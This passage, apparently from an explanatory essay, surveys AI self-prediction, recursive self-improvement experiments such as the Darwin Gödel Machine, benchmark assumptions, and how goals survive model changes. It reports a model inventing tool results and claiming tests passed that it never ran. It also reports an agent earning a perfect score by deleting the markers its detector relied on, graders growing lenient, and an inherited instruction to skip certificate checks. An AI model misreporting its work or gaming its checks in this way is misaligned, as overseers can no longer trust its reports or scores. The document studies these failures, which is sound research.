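| Binder's self-prediction and Introspect-Bench | Mostly what it would say or choose | Learned disposition |
| Plunkett's random weights | How it weighs attributes | Learned disposition |

A model may still describe its frame correctly. It can explain that language models receive tokens instead of letters, because many people have written about this. But such knowledge may describe older systems, and it can't include a weakness nobody has written about.

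Asking a model to predict its own failures comes closer to testing its frame. Lindsey reviews several studies of how well models can judge their own knowledge. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers were fairly well calibrated when the options were suitably formatted. They could also fine-tune models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, and its calibration carried over moderately well to different kinds of question.

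A model may make these forecasts without inspecting the knowledge itself. In one case, Lindsey and his colleagues found that the mechanism for detecting whether a person or thing was familiar to a model seemed to be separate from the one that retrieved facts about it. A model might therefore recognise a scientist's name, predict that it can answer questions about her work, and then fail to name any of her papers correctly. People make similar mistakes when they judge their memory by how familiar something feels.

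Models can also fail when they have all the information they need. The older GPT models, for example, added long numbers less accurately when the digits were grouped from the left than from the right. To test whether a model can identify such a weakness in itself, researchers could ask it to predict its accuracy with each grouping and compare the predictions with the measured results. Accurate predictions would not show whether the model had detected the weakness through introspection or was relying on descriptions in its training data.

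A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text with different tokenizers. If each copy correctly predicted the errors specific to its own tokenizer, general knowledge about language models could not explain the difference between their predictions. This would resemble concept injection, but researchers would change the model's frame instead of a passing state. They would also need a control like the one Singh and colleagues used, because a classifier that sees only the question might predict the same errors from something as simple as the question's length.

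Even a model that did well on this test could predict only how often it fails at a kind of task, not which of two inputs it would get wrong when it can't tell them apart.

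## Changing the frame, and what happens to the goals stated in it

A model that correctly predicts which errors its tokenizer causes still cannot replace the tokenizer. The development process around the model can, and AI systems now take part in that process. They rewrite prompts and tools, select training examples and adjust training procedures. If we count that process as part of the system, the system can change its frame, but it needs a way to tell whether the new frame is better.

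### A rule for revising the bias

Pu and colleagues describe one round of recursive self-improvement in two steps, which we can write as:

1. *h*′ = *A*(*h*, *E*, *B*)
2. (*B*′, *U*′) = *U*(*B*, *h*′, *F*)

Here *h* is the system's current way of doing its tasks and *E* is new experience. The learning process *A* combines them into a new version, *h*′, in a way that depends on the inductive bias *B*, which includes the training objective and the rules for selecting data. The update rule *U* then uses feedback *F* to revise *B*, and can also revise itself. The next round starts from the revised versions.

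Auto-sklearn, which chooses a learning algorithm and its settings with a fixed search procedure, revises *B* but not *U*. Pu and colleagues illustrate the recursive case with a coding program that learns from corrected examples of its own work. At first, its update rule counts past failures and proposes one new way of selecting examples. The rule then proposes its own replacement, which tries several ways of selecting examples and compares the resulting programs.

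The update rule needs its own standard of success. In this example, people fix the task, the acceptance tests and the budget in advance. If the system could also revise the tests, a higher score might only mean that the tests had become easier. Pu and colleagues cite one study in which AI graders became more lenient although the systems they graded had not improved. In another, a model that set problems and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Adding a rule to judge the tests would leave the same problem, because that rule would also need a standard.

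Even with a good standard, evaluators can easily give a new update rule too much credit. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being good, ten proposals have a 65% chance of including at least one good one. A system that makes more attempts will therefore look better at improving itself even if its proposals are no better than before. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new update rules from the same starting point, with the same total resources, and comparing the later improvements each produces.

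### Replacing proof with tests

The original Gödel machine accepts a change to its code only if it can prove that the change is useful, which is impractical for most real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits the program around it. Each round has five steps:

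1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

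The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solved only 20% but has no offspring gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to become a parent.

This helps with improvements that need several changes at once. In the main experiment, two of the changes leading to the best agent lowered the score before later changes raised it above every earlier agent's.

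The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran restricted versions of the search.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
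| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the unimproved starting agent made every change (third row of the table), the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so only the other 11 points of the full method's gain are evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full method cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and this restricted version about $10,000.

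The improvements partly carried over to new conditions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini for the tests, scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent with either Claude model. Some of its changes probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

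The model that suggested improvements on SWE-bench could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have leaked answers in its suggestions. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this, and the gains on Polyglot are also evidence against it.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, which went wrong in a more instructive way. They used their method to search for an agent that didn't make up tool results. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

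The program added special markers to its record whenever it really used a tool, so that invented tool calls could be detected. If the model was imitating such records, the markers would also appear in its own text. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding imitation and using real tools.

One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for example by removing invented results from the text. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes because it had removed the markers from the record, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. The scoring code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could see the code.

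The Gödel machine that triggers a parcel sensor without delivering a parcel has the same fault. Tests let a system adopt useful changes it can't prove useful, but they don't help if the score leaves out what the designers wanted. Here, people found the failure by reading the code that got the perfect score.

### How far recursive revision has gone

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only part of its frame. It does not change the language model's tokenizer, architecture or training objective, the benchmark, or the rules for managing the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor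 and all its descendants.

Pu and colleagues compare several experiments of this kind. The scores and comparisons in the table come from the studies that introduced each system.

| System | What it revised | Length of the experiment | Evidence that the revised process was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | A coding agent's program, prompts and tools | 15 edits | Score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks, but no comparison with a fixed editor |
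| MASS | Work procedures and model weights | 2 cycles | Compared models before and after training, without matching training costs |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the program that edits it | 100 search rounds | Compared editable and fixed editing programs |
| Evo² | The program around a model, and the weights of the model that edits it | Total not reported | Compared trained and untrained editors with the rest held fixed, but left out the cost of training |

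Hyperagents and Evo² provide the strongest evidence, because their comparisons isolate the effect of changing the update process. SICA's rise from 17% to 53% is larger than many reported gains, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agent becoming a better editor. None of these experiments shows that such gains continue over many generations. Pu and colleagues cite an external review that found problems with the methods and scope of automated research.

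Changes can also persist after the reason for them has gone. In an experiment by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno, some benchmark tasks used websites whose security certificates were not signed by a recognised authority. Hyperagents added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction had helped on the original benchmark, and the clean one evidently put too little pressure on the system to remove it.

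### Benchmarks that favour an old frame

A benchmark can also contain assumptions that no one notices. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that such assumptions can survive even when researchers set out to replace the designs that rely on them.

The argument begins with the fact that researchers must turn a broad capability, such as learning, into a task with a score. They treat a high score as evidence of the capability and build systems to score higher. Over time, the field comes to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark measures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, but the real target is assumed to stay the same. Kalaitzidis adds that people's idea of the target can change too, so that nobody notices what current designs lack.

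Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that keep learning on their own after deployment. They suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting the hours of exposure the system needs to learn a language to a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that these measures capture the result of learning but not how it happens. A network with fixed weights might do well because its earlier training had covered similar tasks. He proposes interrupting the feedback the system gets from its surroundings, because a system that learns from this feedback should then do worse.

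This objection is convincing if the aim is to show that a system learns in a particular way. It matters less to someone who only needs working software, since a correct repair is useful however the system found it. The paper also reports no experiments. Kalaitzidis says his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions as well as tests designed by his method, but neither the paper nor the studies of self-improvement described here make that comparison.

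Experiments do sometimes overturn a designer's choice:

- Addition tests showed that older GPT models did better with digits grouped from the right, although their tokenizers grouped them from the left.
- Orbit predictions improved when researchers replaced bins with continuous coordinates and added noise.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files with one that changes a chosen piece of text. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had deliberately made the starting agent simple.

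In all these cases, the old and new designs served the same purpose, and the benchmark measured how well they served it. The short context window in the orbit experiments fits Kalaitzidis's argument better. It represented force more accurately but did worse on a benchmark of ordinary orbit predictions.

The solution in that research was to devise another test, which measured what the network had learned about forces. Kalaitzidis similarly recommends testing systems in conditions unlike their training. A self-improving system cannot devise another test if its benchmark is fixed, and if it is allowed to write its own benchmark, it could choose an easier test instead.

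### When a goal refers to the old model

A development process can find a better frame and still lose the system's original purpose, because the system's goals may refer to things that the new frame no longer contains. De Blanc (2011) called this problem an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An *ontology* here is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world and state its goals.

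His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The new model may predict the world better, but the agent can no longer calculate how well it is meeting its goal.

Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings avoids the problem, because the readings keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The agent that removed the markers from its record shows why this worry is reasonable.

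He proposes translating the goal instead. Let *u* be a utility function, which gives each state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. If φ translates each new state into an old one, the agent can value a new state *s* at *u*(φ(*s*)). When φ gives several possible old states, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

### Three rooms become four

Suppose an agent believes that it lives in a corridor with three rooms: left, middle and right. It can move one room left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from the left.

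The obvious translation matches room 1 with the left room, room 4 with the right room, and rooms 2 and 3 with the middle. If the goal was to stand at the right end, room 4 gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0. The translation agrees with what the agent sees, but not with how it moves. One step right from the middle leads to the right end in the old model, but a step right from room 2 leads only to room 3 in the new one.

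De Blanc's method looks for the best compromise. It uses φ together with a second map, ψ, which translates old states into new ones, and chooses both to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next room after action *x*, *A* gives the probability of each thing the agent might see, and *D* is Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all starting rooms. The first term, for example, translates a room from the new model into the old one, applies the action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction.

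For three and four rooms, at least two translations do better by this measure than the obvious one, and no small adjustment improves either of them. These two are mirror images, so their totals are equal. The table shows the utilities they give for two possible goals.

| New room | Map A matches it with | Goal: right end | Goal: middle | Map B matches it with | Goal: right end | Goal: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
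| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | left | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | left or middle, half each | 0 | ½ | middle | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | middle | 0 | 1 | middle or right, half each | ½ | ½ |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0 | right | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wants to be at the right end goes to room 4 under both maps, but an agent that wants to be in the middle goes to room 3 under map A and room 2 under map B. The two models give no reason to prefer one map, so the second agent's behaviour would depend on an arbitrary choice. A person would probably say either room will do.

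In De Blanc's own example, a model with five rooms replaced one with four, and the best translation his program found sent the agent to the right end, as he thought it should. He reported the best of ten runs, and the program also found several worse solutions. He calls the method ad hoc and notes that it covers only models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

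A more serious weakness would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a hospital robot's old model has a single state for "patient quiet", to which its designers gave a high utility. A better model distinguishes a sleeping patient from an unconscious one. If φ translates both into "patient quiet", then *u*(φ(*s*)) is the same for both, and the robot has no reason to call a doctor for the unconscious patient. Translation preserves the goal the designers wrote, which doesn't include the new distinction, so somebody has to decide how much that distinction matters.

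### Concepts that might survive

It would help to know in advance which concepts a future model could still express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is guaranteed. A *latent* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

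- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂, and the reverse.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two photographs of the same coin, each with its own random specks of dust. Alice's latent is the side of the coin that faces up. It is a natural latent because either photograph shows it and the photographs have nothing else in common. Bob may use a different latent, such as "the side that faces up, together with the specks in the first photograph". Anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent also knows the value of Alice's.

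Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for any latent Bob might use, provided it also satisfies mediation. Mediation requires Bob's latent to contain whatever the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that Alice's latent is something they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be determined from either photograph alone, because Bob could use the whole first photograph or the whole second one as his latent.

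Most useful cases are approximate. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The two results usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair. The average uncertainty about one result, given the other, is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the average uncertainty about the result, given the coin's bias, is at most about 0.12 bits.

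Temperature is another of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be worked out almost exactly from any sizeable portion, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common. If the classical and quantum models make the same predictions about two such portions, and the quantum model's latents explain everything the portions share, then those latents approximately determine the temperature in the classical model. The goal of de Blanc's agent can therefore survive even if atoms disappear from its model.

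### Where the guarantee runs out

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. If two thermometers each give a noisy reading, the true temperature may explain why the readings tend to agree, but neither reading is enough to determine it. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which of Bob's internal numbers correspond to Alice's concept, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as hard work.

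The condition that both models make the same predictions is a bigger problem for a changing frame, because systems usually adopt a new model when the old one predicted something badly. In the corridor, two steps right from the left end lead to the right end in the old model but not in the new one. The theorem can still apply to parts of the world where the models agree, as with the two portions of gas, but the goal may be about other parts.

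Small average errors may also matter more to an agent that pursues a goal than to one that only makes predictions. In the coin example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. An agent that searches for states with high utility might find the rare states where the translation is wrong, much as the search for honest tool use exposed a flaw in the detector.

Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of human language and the convergence of representations in neural networks as evidence that different minds often share concepts. Later tests found that this convergence is mostly coarse. Even strong convergence would not show that the shared concepts include everything people value. If the two patients with identical notes differ in an illness whose only sign is paleness, that illness can't be inferred from the notes alone. It is therefore not a natural latent over the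 notes and the face, and the guarantee doesn't cover it, however much it matters to the patient.
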